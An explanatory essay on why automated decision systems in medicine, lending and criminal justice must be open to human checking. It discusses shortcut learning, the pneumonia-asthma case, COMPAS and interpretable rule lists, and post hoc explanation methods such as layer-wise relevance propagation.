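# Why automated decision systems in high-stakes domains must be open to human checking

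## How an accurate model can rely on the wrong cues

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person or about an action on which someone's safety depends. Hospitals use such systems to estimate which patients are in danger, banks to decide who gets credit, parole boards to judge who may reoffend, and employers to sort applications. Many of these systems contain a model trained on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody specifies which cues the model should use. The developers then test the model on records they held back from training, and a good score on that test is usually the main argument for using it.

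Such a score shows that the model's answers agree with the records, but not what in the records produced those answers. A system can therefore do very well in tests while relying on something that no competent doctor or loan officer would accept as a reason. Researchers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether people must be able to check for such cues before a system is used, and if so, which people and how.

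### Terms

A critical domain is a field in which a wrong decision can cause someone to lose their life, liberty, health or livelihood. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these domains by the consequences of errors. Good average performance is enough for a phone camera that sometimes misses a face or a translation service that sometimes garbles a sentence, because these errors do little harm, but in medicine or driving a single wrong output can injure someone.

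A cue is any feature of the input that changes a model's output. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations hold in the world at large, and others arise only from how people collected the data. Ordinary training doesn't discourage either kind, because it rewards right answers however the model reaches them. A model tends to use a shortcut that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

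Three roles recur in the debate. The designer is the expert who builds the system, the end user acts on its output, and the affected person is the one the decision concerns. In a hospital, these might be an engineer, a doctor and a patient.

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out how a system reaches its outputs, so the same system may be transparent to the engineer and not at all to the patient. A system is auditable if an independent examiner has the access and records needed to check it. For example, a company might open its software and logs to an inspector, while the doctor using the system sees only a number. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, and opaque if the calculation is too complex to follow or the owner keeps it secret.

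### Clever Hans

A standard example of a shortcut is Hans, a stallion that seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s, and an official commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, as he reports in *Clever Hans*. When Hans had to tap out a number written on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not. With large blinders on, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

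More exhibitions would not have exposed this, because a questioner who knew the answer would have stood in front of the horse at every one. Samek and Müller call models with the same weakness "Clever Hans" predictors. One example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. These models do well on their test sets because the test sets contain the same accidental cue as the training data.

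### The pneumonia model

The best-known medical case dates from the mid-1990s, when a project spanning several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to use the prediction before admission, so that patients at high risk would go into hospital and patients at low risk would go home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are opaque. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

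Another method in the comparison produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in the lecture slides *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. None of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues revisited for their 2015 paper recorded treatment after admission, so a model trained on it could find that asthmatics had better outcomes but could not find the reason.

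The project decided against the neural networks. It could have fixed the asthma error, for example by dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but the researchers worried about what else the networks might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment and so looked safe in the records, and nobody could have checked whether the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but someone could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

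Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on data from 14,199 patients in the project, of whom 1,542 had died. The model again treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain this way, two patterns that the original team had not recognised.

No neural network from the project ever decided which patients went home, though people sometimes retell the case as if a dangerous system had been in use. The harm is a very plausible prediction based on medical knowledge from outside the dataset. The records could hardly show how asthmatics fare without intensive care, because most of them had received it.

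### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that all asthmatics who arrive with pneumonia get intensive care, and 5 in 100 die. Without intensive care, 20 in 100 would die. Among other pneumonia patients, 11 in 100 die. A model that fits these records will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. Both predictions are correct under present care.

Now the developers test the model on records they held back, including another 100 asthmatics from the same hospitals. Those patients also went to intensive care, and about 5 of them died, as the model predicted. Suppose a doctor had built a rival model that put the risk for asthmatics at 20%, which is the right figure for deciding who can safely stay at home. Because that model would predict 20 deaths among these 100 patients, it would score much worse on the test than the model with the wrong figure.

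External validation, which means testing a model on data from places or times not used to build it, would not help here unless some of the new hospitals treated asthmatics differently. Most would also send asthmatics to intensive care, because doing so is good medicine.

The hospitals then use the model to decide admissions and send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, including all the asthmatics.

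| 100 asthmatics with pneumonia (invented figures) | Deaths the model predicts | Deaths that occur |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, all in intensive care | 5 | 5 |
| Held-out records, all in intensive care | 5 | about 5 |
| After the model sends them home | 5 | 20 |

Fifteen people die who would otherwise have lived. The model is the same in the second and third rows, but in the third, its use has changed the treatment that had made its forecast true.

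In this example, anyone who counts the deaths can spot the mistake, because there are 20 where the model predicted 5. In other cases, a model's predictions come true even though using it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre reserves the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients it would have helped, and they now die sooner, much as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens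 and the model separates them at least as well as before, so anyone who monitored only its accuracy would miss the harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a past in which either everyone or no one got the treatment. In this setting, good performance on historical data, including in external validation, does not guarantee that decisions based on the model will help patients. Harm can appear as either a fall or a rise in AUC after deployment. It appears as a fall when hospitals used to treat everyone and now reserve treatment for patients at high risk of a bad outcome, as in the pneumonia example, and as a rise in the radiotherapy example. The researchers prefer a randomised trial that compares patient outcomes with and without the model. This method, which has its own section below, checks the model's results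 rather than the cues it relies on.

Asthma is an awkward example of a shortcut, because it matters a great deal to a pneumonia patient and a doctor would want any model to take it into account. The mistake is to treat it as a sign of safety when deciding who can do without hospital care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for actuarial use, since a health insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. It needs repair only before it guides treatment. Judging a cue therefore requires knowing what decision will depend on it, as well as examining the model and the data.

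### The argument in four premises

The case for human checking generalises from examples like these. It has four premises:

1. In critical domains, errors are costly.
2. Test data share the flaws of the training data, so a good test score does not rule out reliance on a wrong cue.
3. People with knowledge of the domain can tell sound cues from unsound ones.
4. They can do so only if they see which cues the model uses.

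If all four hold, then someone with the right knowledge must be able to see which cues a system relies on before it starts making decisions in a critical domain. The argument does not establish whether this should be the designer, the end user or an outside examiner, or whether the model itself must be interpretable or a separate explanation of an opaque model is enough.

Hardly anyone disputes that errors in high-stakes domains do serious harm, but this premise supports both sides of the argument. A model that ranks patients less accurately also makes errors, and they are just as harmful. The pneumonia project passed over its most accurate models, accepting a known loss of accuracy to avoid the risk of unknown errors.

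The evidence for the second premise goes beyond asthma, and some of it also comes from pneumonia records. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* describes 18,715 pneumonia cases from 1996 to 1999 that researchers had sorted into severity classes using hospital data. Patients in the class that should have been healthiest died at almost twice the rate of those in the next class. A manual review found that many of them belonged in a much more serious class. When patients arrived gravely ill and died in the emergency department, staff had spent little time recording their symptoms, so they looked healthy on file. By contrast, in the data that Caruana and colleagues used, patients without a result for blood urea, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. In one set of records, an empty field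 could mean that the patient seemed well, and in another that the patient had died before staff could fill it in. Testing the model on held-out records from the same source would confirm whichever meaning it had learned.

The third premise holds well for glaring errors but less well for others. Any doctor would reject the asthma rule on sight. Caruana and colleagues say only that they suspect the same explanation for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and that someone should investigate. In their model, predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They find the second harder to explain. Doctors may treat the very old differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. They also warn that even an interpretable model rests on correlation. The person reading it therefore has to supply the causal explanation, and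 may find none or get it wrong.

The way the asthma problem came to light is decent support for the fourth premise, though what the neural networks had learned remains an inference. A second, readable model trained on the same kind of data happened to contain the asthma rule, and the researchers inferred, without examining the networks, that they must have learned the pattern too. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same research, adds that the 1990s networks probably also took chest pain and heart disease as good signs. No one knew at the time because the rule-based model had learned no rules about either, which suggests that reading one model is an unreliable way to find out about another.

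Each premise has critics. The following sections describe the rival positions, then test the premises against the evidence.

### What explanations are for

Checking for bad cues is one of four reasons to want an explanation that Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) list in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The first is to verify the system, as when medical experts check that a model relies on the right features. The second is to improve it, since weaknesses are easier to find in a model people understand. Two models can have the same test score but rely on largely different features, so a designer cannot use the score to choose between them. The third is to learn from the system. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and, in the second game, played a move that a Go expert said he had never seen a human play. The fourth is to comply with the law, which may require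 someone to take responsibility for a wrong decision, or entitle a person refused a bank loan to know why.

These purposes serve different people. Improvement is mostly the designer's concern, while the rejected borrower cares about the law and has little use for a list of the model's weaknesses. The first and third purposes also use existing knowledge differently. The first, verification, means checking a model's cues against what people already know to be sound. The third, discovery, means learning a pattern from the model that people did not know before, so existing knowledge alone cannot show whether the pattern is right.

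## The case for models that people can read in full

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should check which cues a system uses by reading the model itself. For high-stakes decisions, she would accept an opaque model, with or without a post hoc explanation, only if no interpretable model is as accurate.

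Her main argument is that the usual post hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first imperfectly. If it matched the first model everywhere, the owner could use it instead and discard the opaque one. So if anyone still needs both, the two must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the judge or doctor reading it can't tell whether their case is one of those.

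Even an imitation that matches a model's outputs may not be faithful to how the model produces them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data that Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race, so an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant might then read that the model predicted he would be arrested because he is black, when it never used his race.

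Models that people can't read also cause practical problems. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, but can't adjust a model's score for this without knowing what the score already includes. And if a second model is used to explain the first, the designer has two to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

Explanations of opaque models can still help people find a wrong cue, even though this argument shows that they are incomplete. Rudin comes close to granting this when she discusses a neural network that read chest X-rays and used the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, and so would an opaque model with an explanation. A partial explanation can catch a shortcut that crude, but it is less reassuring to people worried about errors they haven't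 thought of, as in the pneumonia project.

Rudin suggests that regulators forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

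### Three kinds of interpretable model

A scoring system gives a few whole-number points for each of a few features and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when the Burgess model counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" as points towards violating parole. Anyone who reads those features can see what is wrong with the model. Newer methods choose the points from data. One of them, RiskSLIM, looks for the best-fitting combination of whole numbers from −10 to 10, with a penalty for each feature that gets points. This is much harder than fitting ordinary weights and rounding them, but according to Rudin, rounding tends to produce less accurate scores.

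A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must remove errors on at least 1% of the training cases to offset its penalty.

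There are too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time, and later rules can't undo the mistakes made by earlier ones. If the mistakes and penalty from the opening rules together exceed the R of the best complete list found so far, the program can discard every list with that opening. It eventually examines or excludes every list, so it can prove that none has a lower R on the training data, though not that the cues are sound. If the best list still performs badly, the designer knows that the fault lies with the rule-list form or the available features rather than the search.

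A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The intercept β₀ is the starting value for everyone. The curve f₁ might show how much each year of age adds to the score, and a pairwise term covers two features that matter in combination, such as age and a test result. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed formula turns the total into a probability. Because the model only adds these terms together, users can easily isolate each feature's contribution, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Caruana and colleagues could see predicted risk jump at particular ages because they used this kind of model in 2015.

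### COMPAS and the three-rule list

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It takes 137 inputs from a questionnaire, and Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that developed it, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored, and argued that the score was biased against black defendants. Angelino and colleagues used the same records to find out whether a readable model could do as well. One of their lists reads:

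1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new offence within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

The first rule doesn't apply to a 23-year-old woman with two prior offences. The second does, so the list predicts that she will reoffend. If she had only one prior offence, she would reach the last line and the prediction would be "no". She and her lawyer can work this out themselves. They can also object to the rules. For example, the first one predicts a new offence for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

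Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 records into ten parts, then trained rule lists on nine parts and tested them on the tenth, repeating this ten times. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average, and COMPAS in 66.0%, when a medium or high score is counted as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is well within the variation between test sets, so COMPAS's secret formula and 137 inputs gave it no measurable advantage in accuracy here.

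Neither result is impressive. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's file reoffended, so someone who predicted that no one would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. When nothing predicts an outcome well, using a simple model sacrifices less accuracy.

The rule lists also had much the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS, wrongly predicting reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. But the lists use only age, sex and past crimes, so the researchers could suggest a reason. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, and had 4.4 past crimes on average against 2.6 for white defendants. Outsiders can only guess at the COMPAS formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct it and concluded that it probably doesn't treat age as its documentation describes. If they are right,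 ProPublica's statistical case that COMPAS depends on race rests on a false assumption, but only the company can confirm this.

The ten training runs also show a weakness of readable models. Their age bands differed slightly from those in the list above. In seven runs, the second rule covered only ages 21 and 22, so the woman in the example would have got a "no". The other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, which would have given her a "yes". Her result depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Rudin regards this kind of instability as an advantage because experts can choose among equally accurate models, but the woman might reasonably disagree.

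### Glenn Rodriguez

Rudin and colleagues recount that a parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his COMPAS form only after the board's decision. To change the outcome, he had to show that the mistake had affected his score, which he couldn't do without the formula. With a rule list, he could have corrected the entry and read off the new answer.

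The number of inputs made a mistake more likely. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of forms with 137 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. But an error in one of three inputs is more likely to change the result. Public and simple scores go wrong too. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into one such system, and the defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander.

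Rodriguez's case is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if the company published it, since its documentation describes a sum of weighted parts. Rodriguez could have checked his score if the company had published the formula. Prisoners have since gone to court for access to the formula, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes a 2021 order that let Rudin review the material under restrictions.

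### The Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. In her theory, they often don't because many different models often fit one dataset almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error. If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 34% or less. A larger set is more likely to include a model people can read.

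*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this mathematically under certain assumptions. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ. If everything within δ of a complex model is in the Rashomon set, its simple neighbour is in the set too, and is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the reasoning to several such complex models. If they are at least 2δ apart, each has a different simple neighbour, so a larger set guarantees more simple models.

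Noise makes large Rashomon sets more common, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). When chance plays a big part in the outcome, a very flexible model will fit random patterns in the training data, so designers have to use simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. This applies to predicting reoffending, where much depends on things no file records. As a rough test, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

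This proof depends mostly on the assumption that a simple model lies close to every complex one. That is plausible for a table with a dozen meaningful columns but much less so for photographs. "Simple" is also meant mathematically, as in a formula with fewer powers, so a doctor might still be unable to follow a simple model. The Rashomon set contains only models that fit the records well. In the invented pneumonia example, the model with the right figure for asthmatics fitted the records worse, so it might not be in the set. The theory gives reason to expect a readable model as accurate as the opaque one, but someone would still have to read it and correct the cues it relies on.

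### Results on tabular data

Hospital records, loan files and criminal histories are often tabular data, with one row per person and one column per feature, such as age or blood pressure. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, the interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones.

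She also describes predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm made at most a 1% difference, while reading the results and fixing the data problems they exposed made a much larger one. Readability improved accuracy here because her team could rebuild the dataset, and a benchmark with fixed data doesn't measure that benefit.

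Recent comparisons on fixed data mostly support her on additive models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines are a modern form of additive model, while LightGBM and XGBoost combine many decision trees and are opaque.

| Method | Kind of model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive, with pairwise terms | 0.919 |
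| LightGBM | Opaque, many trees | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | Opaque, many trees | 0.917 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules | 0.912 |
| IAIML-R | Compact interpretable model | 0.911 |
| IAIML-A | Compact interpretable model | 0.905 |

The additive model's narrow lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages work out to about 0.908 for the additive model and 0.909 for LightGBM, effectively a tie. This result is fairly trustworthy because the researchers were promoting the two compact models at the bottom of the table and had nothing to gain from the additive model doing well. Those compact models trail the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC, so performance drops when designers ask for a model short enough to take in quickly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, also finds that methods built to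 produce sparse models, with few parts, take significantly longer to train.

The evidence is mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that beats the interpretable models it was tested against on nearly all the datasets, though it only equals logistic regression on one. Its designers call it interpretable because an added component separates the network's internal activity into distinct features. But a neural network still computes those features, so a person can't follow the whole calculation. The researchers were also testing their own method, and Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, which exaggerates the differences. Her warning also applies to advocates of interpretable models, including Rudin herself, who co-authored the CORELS paper.

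How much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model also depends on the kind of model. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression performed much worse than the neural networks, so a hospital choosing between them would have had to give up substantial performance for a model it could read. On today's evidence, a designer working with tabular data should at least try an additive model before claiming to need an opaque one.

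### Images, text and language models

None of this carries over easily to images. Unlike a column marked "age", a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a short list of pixels with weights. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that deep neural networks, which build their own features over many layers, generally perform best in fields with plentiful data.

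Rudin proposes building readable steps into the network. A prototype network for identifying birds learns typical parts of each species from the training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it looks for areas that resemble these prototypes, scores each resemblance, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. The user can see which part of the new bird resembled which part of an earlier one. The network uses these resemblances to reach its answer, so they are not an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

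But a deep network still calculates the resemblance. The user can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched their colour, their texture or the lighting in the photographs. If the word "portable" had been part of a prototype in the X-ray case, a radiologist would probably have spotted it. But a radiologist could mistake a subtler cue, such as the contrast typical of one hospital's machine, for a resemblance between two lungs.

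In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates a set of concepts that people have named, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur or a narrowed joint. A simple, readable model then makes the decision from those concepts alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spur can change that entry and see what happens to the result, but can't read how the network got from the pixels to "bone spur". Someone also has to choose the concepts and usually label thousands of images with them. If the list omits something important, either the model becomes less accurate or the network encodes the missing information in its estimates of the other concepts.

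Rudin defends these methods by arguing that interpretability means different things in different fields. That is reasonable, but it lowers the standard. A person can follow all of the three-rule list, but only the last stage of a prototype network or concept bottleneck. For images, the claim that making a model readable doesn't reduce its accuracy is plausible only if "readable" has this weaker meaning.

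Large language models are even harder to replace with interpretable models. They compute each word using billions of learned numbers, and no interpretable model comes close to matching them on open-ended text. When the decision is narrow, a designer could have a language model fill in a fixed form from a patient's notes and let a scoring system decide from the form. The first step would remain opaque, but a nurse could compare the form with the notes. This approach isn't available when the task is to hold a conversation or write the notes.

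### Bad data and long models

A readable model can still be built from bad data, as the three-rule list was. ProPublica wanted to know who had reoffended within two years of a COMPAS assessment. Its data ended in late March 2016, so it should have excluded everyone assessed after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped these later cases only if the person had not reoffended. Its file of 7,214 people therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Without them, the reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

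An error like this can change a rule, because CORELS labels each rule with the most common outcome among the people it covers. In an invented example, a rule covers 45 people who reoffended and 55 who did not, so the right label is "no". ProPublica's file had about 40% too many reoffenders. If the same excess applied to this group, the file would show 63 reoffenders and 55 others, and the label would change to "yes". Nobody could find the error in the data by reading the rules, which would look just as sensible with either label. Barenstein found it by plotting the dates on which people were assessed.

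The correction also makes the accuracy figures look worse. It has little effect on COMPAS's accuracy, but with the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2%, always predicting that a person won't reoffend would be right 64% of the time, almost as often as COMPAS. COMPAS and the rule list are still tied, but both barely improve on that constant prediction.

A model can also be too long to understand as a whole. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. People can read an additive model with 40 curves and a dozen pairwise terms one curve at a time, but few could keep all of it in mind. In a long rule list, the thirtieth rule applies only to people the first 29 did not cover, so a reader needs to know those rules to understand it.

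Rudin suggests keeping the reason for each decision short even if the model is long. A bank could refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions applied, such as four or more bad debts, or a recent missed payment combined with a high share of missed payments. A refused applicant would need to see only the condition that applied to her, and it would be the true and complete reason. But a designer or examiner looking for wrong cues would still have to read several hundred conditions, and might miss the bad one. A later section describes experiments on whether people notice bad cues even in short models.

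## The case for explaining complex models after training

Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller, Sebastian Lapuschkin and their colleagues argue that people can check a deep network even where no fully readable model can match it, as is common with images, sensor signals and free text. After training, investigators apply a method that explains the network's outputs, look for cues that make no sense, and fix the model or the data before anyone relies on the network. Samek and Müller add that scientists long kept to linear models because they could see what these had learned, and that explanation methods now let them use more powerful models and still see what the models have learned.

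These shortcuts also occur outside photography. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from sensor data but relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. Other models judged whether a text was positive or negative by how often it used words like "the" and "of".

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a single explanation of a whole model is rarely enough. A linear model gives each feature the same weight in every case, but a deep network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow. Averaging the explanations for all ships would show only that the middle of the picture matters, so investigators explain one output at a time.

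Rudin objected that a post hoc explanation is an imperfect copy of the model. This is true of methods that fit a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, but less true of methods that use the network's internal numbers, because these involve no second model. They still leave out most of the calculation, however. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no method could yet do this.

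### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Their main tool is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides a network's output score among the pixels of the image. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. LRP goes through the same network backwards:

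1. Start with the output score for one class, such as "horse".
2. Divide the score among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to it.
3. Divide each neuron's share in the same way among the neurons that fed into it. A neuron that fed several others adds up what it gets from each.
4. Repeat this, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

As a formula, the share of neuron i is

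R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the share that neuron j in the layer above has already received, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, typically its output times the weight between them. The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons k that fed into j. The fractions for each j therefore add up to 1, so the shares at every layer sum to the original score.

Suppose a network with three input pixels gives "horse" a score of 10, with 8 points coming from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Neuron A received 3 units from a pixel in a copyright tag and 1 from a pixel on the horse, so 6 of its 8 points go to the tag pixel and 2 to the horse pixel. Neuron B received equal amounts from the horse pixel and the grass pixel, so each pixel gets 1 point.

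| Pixel | Share through A | Share through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Colouring each pixel by its total produces a heatmap. Investigators can also add up the totals in any region, and in this case they would find that 60% of the score came from the tag.

In real networks, some contributions are negative. If a neuron receives +5 and −4, the formula divides by 1 and produces shares of 500% and −400%. LRP therefore comes with several rules, which treat positive and negative contributions separately or add a small constant to the denominator. The investigator's choice of rule affects the map. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared several saliency methods and found none that came first on every measure. A later section covers how far such maps can be trusted.

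Lapuschkin and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, compare it with an older method, sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Their example is a network that played the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The network learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around above it and score points quickly. The LRP maps assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel during training. The sensitivity maps assigned it none and highlighted the area around the ball, where a change in the ball's position would have affected the output most.

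### The copyright tag

The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark comes from the same paper. The researchers compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs for testing whether a program can recognise 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The other was a deep network that its designers had first trained on a much larger collection. On horses the two were nearly level, with an average precision of 80.5% for the older design and 81.6% for the network. (Average precision is high if a model ranks pictures containing a horse above pictures without one.)

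The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about 20% of the photographs with horses. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and researchers had used them for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

To test the cue, the researchers removed only the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier, which had correctly found no horse in the original, now detected one.

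A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures can't account for the classifier's whole score. Many of the other pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on hurdles and obstacles. It recognised boats by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. To measure this reliance on surroundings, the researchers divided the average relevance of pixels outside the object by the average inside it. The ratio was mostly much lower for the network than for the classifier, except for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which tend to appear in the same rooms.

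The editing tests are better evidence than the heatmaps, because anyone can repeat them without trusting LRP. The classifier would probably also have scored lower on photographs from another source, but no one would have known from the lower score to look in the corner.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Somebody had to look through those heatmaps one by one, which isn't practical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups:

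1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering. This method compares the maps with one another and derives a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the similarities.
4. Look for a large gap between one eigenvalue and the next, which indicates that the maps fall into clearly separate groups.

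A person then examines a few groups instead of thousands of images. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures formed four groups, centred on the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. Sorting the photographs themselves would not have produced these groups, since two pictures that look quite different can have the same tag in the corner.

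SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound in the horse comparison. The network accepts only square images, so its designers had padded other images by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps centred on it. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably.

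A person still has to decide whether a group represents a sensible cue. The method probably works best for cues that stay in roughly the same place, as the tag and the blue strips did. It is of little use for a cue spread over the whole image, such as a colour tint, because there is no particular spot for a heatmap to highlight.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

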